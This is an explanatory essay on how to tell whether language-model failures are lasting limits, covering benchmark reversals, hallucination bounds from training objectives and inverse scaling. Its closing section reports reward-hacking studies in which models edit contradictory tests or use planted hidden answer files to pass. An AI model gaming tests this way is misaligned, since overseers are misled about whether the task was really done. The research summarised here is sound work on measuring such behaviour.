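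A low benchmark score may not be a permanent limit, since a later model can score much higher. In ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles, the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. OpenAI's o3 model scored 3.0% in May 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's own results table listed GPT-6 Astra at 95.0%.

If that figure is right, the failure measured in 2025 was gone within 16 months, so it was not a lasting limit of such models. But the two scores don't show what removed it. Between o3 and Astra, OpenAI could have changed the data, the amount of training, the length of the reasoning and parts of the architecture.

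A dispute over logic puzzles raised a different problem. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI on increasingly hard versions of four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Beyond a certain puzzle size, accuracy fell to zero. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, though they were well below their output limit. The Apple researchers saw this as a fundamental limit of current reasoning models.

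Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the collapse came mainly from the design of the test. The strongest point is that a river-crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, yet the grader counted every answer to those versions as a failure.

Lawsen's point about the Tower of Hanoi is weaker. He estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 or 13 disks at most. But most models failed before they reached nine disks, which need only about 5,000 tokens. In an earlier version of his reply, Lawsen assumed much longer answers and put the limit at six or seven disks, which would have explained the collapse better. In the corrected version, he argues that models choose to stop early, and quotes output from one model stating that it was shortening its answer.

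Lawsen also asked models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy but acknowledges that he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Writing a well-known program is a different skill from carrying out hundreds of moves without a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues found that giving models the algorithm did not help them, which suggests that the difficulty is in carrying it out.

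A model's success rate can collapse suddenly even if the model has not reached a hard limit. Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability 0.999, and its mistakes are independent and never corrected. It then solves the puzzle with 8 disks 77% of the time, with 10 disks 36% of the time, and with 12 disks less than 2% of the time. If training raised the probability to 0.9999, success with 12 disks would rise to about 66%. This calculation is rough because real models can correct some of their mistakes, but it shows how a small improvement in accuracy per move can raise the number of disks at which the collapse occurs.

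The puzzle experiment could not have established a fundamental limit even with a perfect grader, because it varied the difficulty of the puzzles but not the training of the models. A model might fail a puzzle because it cannot represent the solution, because training does not lead it to the solution, or because it was trained too little. The experiment could not distinguish between these causes.

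### When more training is the wrong answer

Despite the reversals, more training does not cure every failure. The small multiplication network stayed at about 1% however long its ordinary training continued, and it needed different training instead.

Some limits of expressivity are also real. According to Quanta Magazine, Binghui Peng and colleagues proved in December 2024 that multilayer transformers cannot solve certain tasks that require combining several facts. A larger model can handle harder versions of such a task, but there will always be versions too hard for it. These proofs usually assume that the model answers directly. A transformer that writes out enough intermediate steps can in theory carry out any computation, so a developer who hits such a limit should first let the model write out its reasoning. Whether training will teach it to use those steps well is again a question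 of learnability.

More training also has side effects. In Xing and colleagues' study, it made some previously correct answers wrong. It is less reliable for removing unwanted behaviour than for teaching a missing skill, because it may only hide the behaviour.

A developer can often tell from a few runs whether more data is a realistic option. Suppose each fourfold increase in data cuts the failure rate by a fifth, from 20% to 16% and then to 12.8%. The failure rate is still falling, so the model looks undertrained. But if the trend continues, reaching 1% will take more than seven million times as much data as the last run. The developer should then try a different loss or data format on the same network. If those attempts also fail, the developer should report that the model did not learn the skill with these methods and this budget.

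## Ask whether the training objective predicts the failure

Some failures persist through extra training because the training itself reinforces them. For example, a model trained to predict text learns to assign higher probability to common wordings, which makes it more likely to err when the correct answer is an unusual piece of text. The first of the five markers covers such cases.

### How to run the test

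The test combines a prediction with an intervention:

1. Write down what training optimises at each stage, and on what data. Post-training counts too, since human ratings may reward flattery, for instance.
2. From this alone, work out where the failure will appear, in which direction the failure rate will move and, if possible, by how much. Record the prediction before looking at any results.
3. Measure the failure on pairs of cases that differ in the predicted factor and in as little else as possible.
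4. Change the objective, keep the data the same and measure again. If that costs too much, change the part of the data on which the prediction depends.

Predicting the failure before seeing it matters because an investigator can use next-word prediction to explain almost any failure afterwards. GPT-4 once counted 30 letters in a list that contained 29. One explanation is that the number 30 is more common in text than 29. But if the model had answered 28, the investigator could have blamed the tokenizer and felt just as sure.

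If a result is three times as likely when an explanation is true as when it is false, observing that result triples the odds in favour of the explanation. The odds don't change if the explanation would have fitted the opposite result equally well.

Step 4 is necessary because the predicted failure can occur even if the training objective didn't cause it. For example, rare tasks may be harder than common ones for other reasons.

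### Common and uncommon answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the training objective, next-word prediction (the "autoregression" of the title), to choose their tests. They predicted that language models would do better on common tasks than on equally difficult rare ones, and better when the correct answer is probable text. They expected the probability of the question to matter too, but less. They made these predictions even for *deterministic* tasks, where probability should be irrelevant because there is exactly one right answer.

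Their reasoning about answers starts from Bayes' rule. A model looks for the output with the highest probability given the input, and

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well an output fits the question, and the second measures how common that output is in general. In a deterministic task only one output fits, so the second factor wouldn't affect a perfect model's answer. A real model estimates the fit imperfectly and doesn't fully rule out some wrong outputs. Suppose it estimates that the correct sentence fits a coded message 100 times better than a wrong sentence, but the wrong one is 1,000 times more common in text. The model will then give the wrong sentence 10 times the probability of the correct one.

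To vary the probability of the answer, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site. They made a second set by swapping some words for unlikely ones of the same length, and a third by shuffling the words of the second. They then gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tasks such as decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4's results included these:

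| Factor | Task | Accuracy when common or probable | Accuracy when rare or improbable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Decode a shift cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Answer | Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Task | Translate into Pig Latin, or into a rare variant of it | 42% | 23% |
| Question | Encode a sentence in a shift cipher | 21% | 11% |

All four differences are in the predicted direction. The tokenizer is unlikely to be the main cause, because GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words that it receives as single tokens.

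The predictions were mostly about the direction of the effect, though, and nobody could have derived the 13% figure from the training objective. McCoy and colleagues also claim only that improbable cases are harder for language models, not that models cannot handle them, so they mostly used the simplest prompts.

Predictions of failure depend on the training data as well as the objective. The cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places is about 60 times more common in Internet text than the cipher that shifts by 2, because people use it to hide spoilers. A developer could add examples of the rarer cipher, so poor results on rare tasks may come from too little training on them. The bias toward probable answers looks harder to remove, because it comes from how the model selects outputs.

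### The same tests on o1-preview

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason step by step before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of their earlier study with o1-preview to see what happens when the objective changes.

The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. For example, o1-preview formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time. Scores this high can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", the model sorted the list much more reliably in alphabetical order than in reverse.

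The model still preferred probable answers. On shift ciphers, its accuracy rose from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. Both figures are far higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them is at least as wide. The model also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

These results fit the idea that the two effects have different causes, but they don't isolate the effect of changing the objective. OpenAI has not published the details of o1's training, which probably still included a long stage of next-word prediction, with reinforcement learning added as a second objective. The data presumably changed as well. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the remaining preference could arise while the model writes its reasoning or when it chooses between several lines of reasoning.

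### A prediction that failed on newer models

Both studies tested models that are now outdated. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2. They argue that a model goes wrong when an association that was frequent in its training data outweighs the condition stated in the prompt. For instance, many models advise walking to a car wash 50 metres away, even though the car has to be there, presumably because short distances usually go with walking.

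The main test has 2,925 questions. Each describes two similar scientists in terms that fit both, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. Choosing between only those two names, the models were wrong 2.5% to 37.2% of the time, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. Many of these errors did not come from missing knowledge. With little reasoning, Claude chose the wrong scientist in 23.9% of the questions. In 61% of those cases, it answered both underlying factual questions correctly when asked them separately.

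The simplest version of the theory predicts more errors when the wrong scientist is the more famous one. Hu and colleagues measured fame by the views, length and links of each scientist's Wikipedia page, and found the reverse in all eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. With high reasoning, GPT-5.2 erred on 8.2% of questions when the wrong scientist was more famous and on 13.5% when the wrong scientist was not.

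They concluded that the harmful association must be between a scientist and a particular attribute, such as an award or an institution. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result and could not check it because the companies do not publish their training data. Models may instead have learned more about famous people, including the fact that rules them out. This explanation also came after the result and deserves no more confidence.

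This problem remains even with a mathematical proof. Hu and colleagues prove that the more frequent association wins. But the main version of their proof assumes that the rest of the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates, which is close to assuming the failure. In a more general version, the prompt can shift the balance by a limited amount, and the more frequent association still wins if the difference in frequency is large enough.

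### Why pretraining produces false statements

A stronger prediction would include the size of the failure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives such a prediction for hallucination in a *base model*, one that has only been pretrained. Its central idea is that producing a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore produce some false ones.

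The derivation needs a few symbols:

- V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each.
- p(x) is the probability of statement x in the training distribution, which Kalai and colleagues assume to be free of errors.
- p̂(x) is the probability that the base model produces x.
- err is the model's error rate, the total probability it gives to statements in E.

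The next step is an imaginary "Is it valid?" test. Half of its items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random from E. The model classifies a statement x as valid if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. The share of items it classifies wrongly is err_iiv, which would be 50% for random guessing.

The last symbol, δ, measures *miscalibration*, the mismatch between a model's probabilities and actual frequencies. If A is the set of statements above the threshold, δ is the difference between the probability that the model gives to A and the probability of A in the training distribution.

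The proof looks at the two sides of the threshold separately:

1. Above the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are errors that it accepts. Each one appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model produces it with probability greater than 1/|E|. The model's error rate on this side is therefore at least twice the classifier's.
2. Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are valid statements that it rejects. Valid statements make up only half of the test, so twice this mistake rate equals the share of the training distribution below the threshold.
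3. The model gives the region below the threshold the same total probability as the training distribution does, to within δ.
4. At most |V|/|E| of that probability can go to valid statements, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets 1/|E| or less. The rest goes to errors.

Adding the two sides gives

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The same bound holds for a model that answers questions, with V and E counted separately for each question. Suppose a model has learned the birthdays of 80% of the people it is asked about. For the other 20% it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date then gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects the true date for all of these people. True dates are half of the test, which makes err_iiv 0.10. With one valid date against 364 wrong ones, and δ equal to zero,

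err ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 1/364 ≈ 0.197

The model's actual error rate is 0.20 × 364/365, or about 0.199, so in this example the bound is almost exact. Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as a second valid answer, which lowers the bound to about 0.195.

The argument so far holds whatever the model's training objective. The objective affects the result through δ. Pretraining minimises a loss that is high when the model gives real text a low probability. If the model gives the statements in A too much or too little total probability, multiplying all their probabilities by one suitable factor would reduce that loss. Training that can make this adjustment pushes δ towards zero. If δ were 0.15 in the birthday example, the guaranteed minimum would be under 5%.

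### Facts that appear only once

An investigator rarely knows err_iiv in advance. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues replace it with the share of observations in the training data that appear exactly once. Alan Turing devised this estimator of the probability that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern a birthday that appears only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

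The word "about" covers some large corrections. With N training examples, the theorem guarantees with 99% probability that

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the seen-once share and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For a million examples and a share of 20%, the third term alone is about 12 percentage points, which leaves a guaranteed minimum of about 8% when δ is zero. For 100 million examples the minimum is about 18%.

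*Innovation* (2026) separates two claims in an earlier version of this result. The first is that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate. The second is that its hallucination rate is roughly the probability of the facts missing from its training data. The second claim is more useful to an investigator because it distinguishes a rate that can be small but never zero from one that can't be small either.

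In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) varied the seen-once share directly by generating their own training data. In a simple model that predicts each word from the one before, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50% as the seen-once share rose from 0% to 100%. This is consistent with the bound, even though the hallucination rate was only half the seen-once share, because miscalibration also rose.

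They then held the seen-once share fixed and disturbed the model's calibration. They fine-tuned T5-Small, an older, much smaller language model, on invented biographies, and in the last third of training they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy on questions about particular facts stayed about level, whereas under ordinary training it kept improving slowly.

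With two versions of GPT-2, the same late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8–10%. The theorem allows this because a larger δ lowers the minimum error rate but not necessarily the actual rate. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the prediction about rare facts than for miscalibration as a repair. It also used only small models, and two of the theorem's authors, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, reviewed it for publication.

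### What the bound leaves open

Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know." It avoids errors by being badly calibrated, since it gives that reply far more often than the reply appears in its training text.

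The bound also doesn't show why err_iiv is high. The information may be missing, as with a stranger's birthday, or the model may be poor at the task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered either 2 or 3 when asked how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, counts letters reliably. The inequality covers both kinds of failure, but a better model removes only the second.

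Post-training can also make a model less calibrated. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The bound guarantees much less for such models, yet they still hallucinate, so something else must explain why.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a stranger's birthday therefore has an expected score of 1/365, compared with zero for abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives partial credit at best.

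They propose to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer is correct with probability c then expects

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

points, which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer costs 9 points, and the birthday guess has an expected score of about −9.

This prediction also comes from an objective, in this case a benchmark score. Its direction is clear, but Kalai and colleagues did not retrain a model under the new scoring, so this part of their account lacks the intervention in step 4. A model that abstains more will also give fewer correct answers, and other theorems link avoiding false statements to a loss of breadth.

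### Theorems about every possible model

Other researchers have tried to prove that hallucination is unavoidable whatever the training objective. The best-known attempt is *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), by Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, restate its main theorem in a slightly stronger form: for some definition of an acceptable answer, every language model gives unacceptable answers to infinitely many questions.

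The theorem rests on a diagonal argument, a standard method in the theory of computation. Every language model is a computer program, so in principle one can number them all as model 1, model 2 and so on, and number all possible questions the same way. The proof then defines the acceptable answers to question 1 as everything except model 1's reply, those to question 2 as everything except the replies of models 1 and 2, and continues this way. Some acceptable answer always remains, but model 5 is wrong on question 5 and every later question, and every other model is likewise wrong from its own number onward.

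This argument doesn't depend on training, and it can't be used to predict which real questions a model will get wrong, or how often. The "truth" is constructed only to make every program fail. Even a model that always replies "I don't know" fails, because that reply is unacceptable from some point in the list onwards.

Suzuki and colleagues accept the theorem but prove that the probability of hallucination can still be made arbitrarily close to zero. The two results are compatible because an infinite set can have a tiny probability. If a random draw gives 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4 and so on, infinitely many numbers are greater than 10, but together they come up less than once in a thousand draws on average.

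Their proof uses a program that memorises the training data. It repeats the stored answer to any question in the data and returns a blank for any other. Very long questions are rare, and there are only finitely many shorter ones, so with enough examples the data will include nearly every question people ask. The proof assumes that every training answer is acceptable and that later questions come from the same distribution as the training questions.

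It also needs more than 10³⁰ examples, according to Suzuki and colleagues' formula, for questions of up to 20 characters written with 26 letters and a space. They acknowledge that the number can be huge and do not offer the program as a practical method. They aim to show that when hallucination causes trouble in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument.

This agrees with the bound for base models. The memorising program fails on questions that are missing from its training data, and the seen-once share is an estimate of how common those questions are. More data reduces both the failures and the share, but no developer can collect enough to cover every obscure fact.

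### What a derivation establishes on each rung

If you can change only how you elicit answers from a model, deriving a failure from the training objective shows little about whether you can fix it, because a prompt can supply what training did not. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles into the prompt, the errors Claude made with little reasoning fell from 699 to 5. An operator who has such profiles can use this repair even if training frequencies fully explain the original errors. The repair does not fix the narrower failure of choosing wrongly from memory.

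A sound derivation of the failure from the training objective is most informative when the developer can only repeat the training recipe. The bound it gives applies to every base model trained on the same distribution, so retraining from a new random start will not help. The investigator can skip that run and look for a change to the data or the objective instead.

When a developer can change the data but not the objective, the failure rate should change with the data. A developer can lower the rate for a limited subject, such as one company's products, by making sure each fact appears many times in the training data. Training data will always lack some facts about the whole world, so a calibrated base model's failure rate on those facts will stay above zero and may stay large.

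The old derivation no longer applies once the developer can change the objective too, for example by training the model to abstain or scoring it with a penalty for wrong answers. If the failure persists, the investigator needs a new derivation from the new objective and any earlier stage of training that the developer kept. The results from o1-preview suggest that an earlier stage can still affect the model's behavior.

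The diagonal argument is the only one of these results that still applies when only the task is fixed. It rules out a tolerated failure rate ε of exactly zero, and only for a definition of truth that no real task is known to use. Suzuki and colleagues prove that the argument is no obstacle to any ε above zero.

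## Test whether the failure grows with capability

Better training should make a failure more common if the training objective favours it, and rarer if it comes from a missing skill. Comparing weaker and stronger models therefore helps to tell these causes apart, even when nobody can derive the failure from the objective. A failure shows *inverse scaling* if its rate rises as models get larger, are better trained or reason for longer.

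### How to run the comparison

1. Choose several models of one family that had the same post-training. Models from different companies also differ in data and methods, so capability may not explain a trend across them.
2. Choose a measure of capability. Training compute, the number of calculations used in training, is one option. Another is a general score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.
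3. Fix the metric, the prompt and the tolerated failure rate before looking at any results.
4. Test every model on the same cases and plot the failure rate against capability.
5. Vary the length of reasoning in a separate experiment, on one model with fixed weights.

A rising failure rate suggests that the failure is intrinsic. But a failure can become more dangerous even as its rate falls. Suppose a coding assistant's rate of harmful edits drops from 4% to 1%, and people then trust it with changes where each failure does ten times as much damage. The expected damage per task is now 2.5 times what it was, so the case for limiting the assistant's use is stronger even though the model has improved.

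Other failures require a skill. A model that cannot edit files cannot delete a failing test, so the rate of deleted tests starts at zero and rises when models learn to edit files. That rise shows only that the failure has become possible. To find out whether the failure becomes more frequent after that, the investigator should compare only models that can edit files.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

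The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. One of its tasks, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model can judge from the odds if a bet was worth taking. In the worked examples, the good bets all win and the bad ones all lose. In the final question, the outcome goes against the odds, so a model that has learned to judge by outcomes gets it wrong.

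*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models on eleven of the tasks before the organisers published their own report, *Inverse Scaling* (2023). On six of the eleven, accuracy fell with size and then rose again in the largest models. This may be because these prompts contain an easier task as a distraction. A small model can do neither task and guesses, a medium-sized one does the easier task, and a large one does the task it was asked to do.

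Prompting also helped. With a single worked example in the prompt, none of the eleven tasks still showed a steady decline with size.

OpenAI later reported that GPT-4 also reversed the trend on Hindsight Neglect. *Inverse Scaling* questions whether GPT-4 belongs to the same series as the models before it. If it doesn't, changes in data or post-training might explain the reversal just as well as size.

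Models can also improve with size at first and then get worse, as they did on the contest's prompt-injection task. An investigator who had tested only the smaller models would have concluded that the problem was disappearing.

A trend describes only the range of models in which someone measured it. Investigators can extend that range downward with little compute by testing smaller models, which at least shows whether the curve has already changed direction once. Results from a larger model could disprove the claim that "larger models fail more", but not the claim that "the failure rate rose from 8 to 70 billion parameters".

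### Longer reasoning

A model can also become more capable by writing more reasoning before it answers. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models in two ways. In the controlled test, they asked for different amounts of reasoning. In the natural test, they took five answers to each question and ranked them by length.

One task describes two items, such as an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant sentences containing numbers, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. With five irrelevant sentences, DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest.

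The drop for R1 appeared only in the natural test, which is weaker evidence because a model may write more when it is already confused. On the same study's logic puzzles, OpenAI's o3-mini solved more in the controlled test when asked for more reasoning, but in the natural test its longer answers to a given puzzle were less accurate than its shorter ones. Only the controlled test shows the effect of changing the reasoning setting.

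When the distractions were pieces of Python code, more reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy and raised o3's. Models predicting students' grades relied more on misleading clues as they reasoned longer, but worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues also ran tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize and found that longer reasoning hardly reduced performance. A failure that grows with model size may therefore not grow with reasoning length, so each needs its own curve. If only longer reasoning causes the failure, an operator may be able to fix it with a lower reasoning setting, which is on the first rung of the ladder. The model will then do worse on any other tasks that need longer reasoning.

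### A trend that depends on the scoring rule

A failure can appear to grow or shrink with capability depending on the metric. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, May 2026) compared up to 30 models on forecasting tasks. Some questions were about how games of Freeciv, an open-source strategy game, would continue. The researchers generated the games, so the answers could not be in any model's training data. For each quantity, a model gave five values, including one that it estimated the outcome had a 90% chance of staying below.

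The researchers scored these forecasts in two ways. The Brier score, (p − y)², applies to a yes-or-no event. Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole forecast:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ x])² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, x is the actual outcome, and 1[z ≥ x] is 1 when z is at least x and 0 otherwise. CRPS adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold z. Lower is better for both scores.

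Suppose an epidemic reaches 200 cases. A weaker model had forecast an 80% chance of more than 100 cases and a 90th percentile of 400. A stronger model had forecast a 95% chance and a 90th percentile of 40,000. The stronger model did better at predicting whether cases would exceed 100, with a Brier score of 0.0025 against 0.04 (lower is better). But the penalty on the 90th percentile is a tenth of any overshoot, which is 20 for the weaker model and 3,980 for the stronger one.

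In the experiment, four kinds of Freeciv question concerned quantities that often decline, such as territory. On these questions, at the longest forecasting range, the rank correlation between capability and forecast quality was −0.50 under CRPS, but +0.50 when the researchers calculated Brier scores from the same forecasts. (A correlation of +1 would mean that a more capable model always forecast better, and −1 that it always forecast worse.)

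More capable models recognised fast growth and extended it further, so they overshot badly when the growth stopped. Simulated epidemics support this explanation. When infections grew exponentially before falling, the correlation under CRPS was −0.62, but when a series grew in a straight line before a similar fall, it was +0.61. The pattern also appeared in US measles records from 1928 to 1962 (−0.41 for forecasts 20 weeks ahead), where the researchers had not selected seasons for their severity. For influenza they found no significant trend.

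Most of these comparisons mix models from different companies, trained by different methods. To separate the causes, Merrill and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 at two sizes, 70 and 405 billion parameters, before and after post-training. Greater size and post-training each made the long-range forecasts worse when growth broke down, and the two effects compounded. This is good evidence that capability contributes to the failure, although it comes from two sizes of one model family.

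It still isn't clear whether the failure is intrinsic, because adding context to the prompt can remove the trend in one domain but not in another. Naming the country and start date of a COVID-19 series changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. The same kind of context made no difference for episodes of hyperinflation, even though models correctly identified the crisis 46 of the 48 times they were asked directly.

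Both scoring rules are valid. The Brier score suits a decision that depends on one threshold, such as whether to open an extra ward, while CRPS suits decisions where the harm grows with the size of the error, such as how many beds to buy. The investigator should choose the one that matches the harm and report both if they lead to different conclusions.

### Small models that beat larger ones at reading images

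An investigator who makes enough comparisons will find some in which the smaller model scores higher. In October 2026, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues gave 29,386 questions about images to each of 19 open models from four families (*On the Limits of Scale*). They compared every pair of models within a family on every subtask with at least 20 questions.

A comparison counted as inverse scaling if the questions that only the smaller model got right outnumbered those that only the larger model got right by at least five. This happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%.

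Chance can easily produce a lead of that size. If two equally good models disagree on 20 questions, the smaller one will lead by at least five about 13% of the time. The researchers call their significance tests exploratory because they chose the cases from the same data.

In the strongest cases, the larger model does worse by more than chance would explain. On jigsaw questions, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 84% and one with 30 billion scored 60%. The smaller model got 45 questions right that the larger one missed, and the reverse happened on 9. But the larger model uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so it is not clearly the bigger of the two. After the researchers excluded all models with this design, 193 cases remained.

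Comparing the smallest and largest models in each family is a better test of the general trend. The smaller model led by five or more points in only 9 of these 666 comparisons, so most of the 375 cases are local dips in an uneven curve. For example, on one engineering subtask, InternVL models scored 28% with 1 billion parameters, 62% with 38 billion and 28% again with 241 billion. All the scores on that subtask are multiples of 1/29, so it probably has only 29 questions.

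Saxena and colleagues then asked both models in each case to reason step by step, which weakened the effect but did not remove it. The smaller model's median lead fell from 8 questions to 0, but 96 of the 375 cases still met the threshold. The larger models improved less than this fall suggests, because the smaller model lost accuracy in 251 cases. The larger models correctly answered 43.5% of the questions that only the smaller model had got right before.

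### The brevity experiment

In another experiment, a simple prompt seemed to remove most inverse scaling. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, April 2026) tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. On 115 of them (7.7%), small models did better on average than large ones.

Hakim suspected that the large models talked themselves into mistakes. To test this, he gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models, first with the usual prompt and then with a limit of, for example, 50 words for a mathematics problem:

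| Prompt | Small models correct | Large models correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Short answer required | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |

The limit cut the median length of the large models' answers from 197 tokens to 78. The large models even overtook the small ones on mathematics word problems and science questions. Hakim concludes that the large models already had the ability and that the usual prompt failed to bring it out.

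As with the repairs that Xing and colleagues counted, chance probably explains some of this change, because Hakim chose the problems because they showed the gap. Suppose a small and a large model each have a 70% chance of answering any problem correctly, independently of each other. On average, only the small model will be right on 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of the problems. If an investigator selects only those, the gap is 100 points. If both models try them again with the same ability, the expected gap is zero.

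Averaging over many models reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Repeating the usual prompt doesn't reveal it either, because Hakim had the models always choose the most probable next token, which should reproduce the same lucky and unlucky answers. Chance can also push the gap past zero, since large models usually do better on these benchmarks.

Two results suggest that brevity had a real effect. The small models lost only 3.1 points, whereas they should have dropped well below 84.4% if luck explained everything. And on BoolQ, a reading test, the gap stayed about the same (23.5 points before and 24.3 after), although chance should have shrunk it too, since the problems were chosen in the same way. Brevity may have hurt the large models there because the questions require combining information from several sentences.

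The size of the effect is uncertain. Hakim calls the reduction an upper bound because he chose the large models partly for their tendency to overthink. Two of those four models, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, are also too small to meet his own definition of a large model.

A fairer test would use one set of prompts to select the problems and another to measure the gap. It would also include a control prompt that changes the wording without asking for brevity. The difference in results between the control prompt and the short-answer prompt would then be the effect of brevity.

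### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the reward or test instead of doing the task. Many people expect it to grow with capability, since a more capable model can find more flaws. But the rate has two parts:

hacking rate = P(the model finds a usable flaw) × P(the model exploits the flaw, once found)

How often a model misuses flaws depends on its opportunity, meaning how often it finds one, and its tendency to misuse the ones it finds. Greater skill increases opportunity, and it may also increase tendency.

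*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models nearly the same opportunity to cheat. It used programming problems whose tests had been changed to contradict the written description, and told models to follow the description. A model could pass only by cheating, for instance by editing the tests. On problems from real software projects, the more capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5 cheated on 76% of them in one version of the benchmark. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Sonnet 3.7.

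The prompt also mattered. On a set of shorter problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% of the time with one that told it to stop and report faulty tests. A tendency that changes this much with the instructions is hard to describe as a fixed consequence of capability.

*The Memory Trap* (2026) tested newer Claude models on the same benchmark, with and without notes saved from earlier harmless interactions. The table shows the share of finished runs in which each model cheated.

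| Model | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 22% | 34% |

Without notes, the newer model cheated less in both the Opus and the Sonnet lines, so cheating doesn't always increase from one version to the next. Greater capability may not be the reason it fell, because Anthropic may also have changed the post-training. With notes, Opus 4.8 cheated as often as Opus 4.7, so the improvement depended on the test conditions.

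Comparisons between companies don't show a clear trend either. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in text games, such as a hidden file containing the answer, and recorded every use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 won similar shares of the games they played without a shortcut (58.3% and 56.9%), but Sonnet took a shortcut in 9.5% of trials and GLM in 25.9%. Across all 12 models, the correlation between the win rate without shortcuts and the rate of taking them is about 0.33. Without Gemma 4, by far the weakest player, it falls to about 0.08.

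Task difficulty mattered more consistently. When Roth and colleagues made three of the games harder, most of the five models they tested took shortcuts more often. They ran only 10 games for each combination of model, game and difficulty, so the individual rates are rough.

Comparisons on a fixed set of tasks can mislead, because a stronger model finds the same tasks easier and may hack less for that reason alone. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave models 154 hard programming problems and found no significant trend in hacking over time. Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less as they became more capable, but the researchers couldn't rule out that the hacking had moved to harder problems. An investigator should therefore also compare models on tasks that are equally hard for each model, such as those it solves honestly about half the time.

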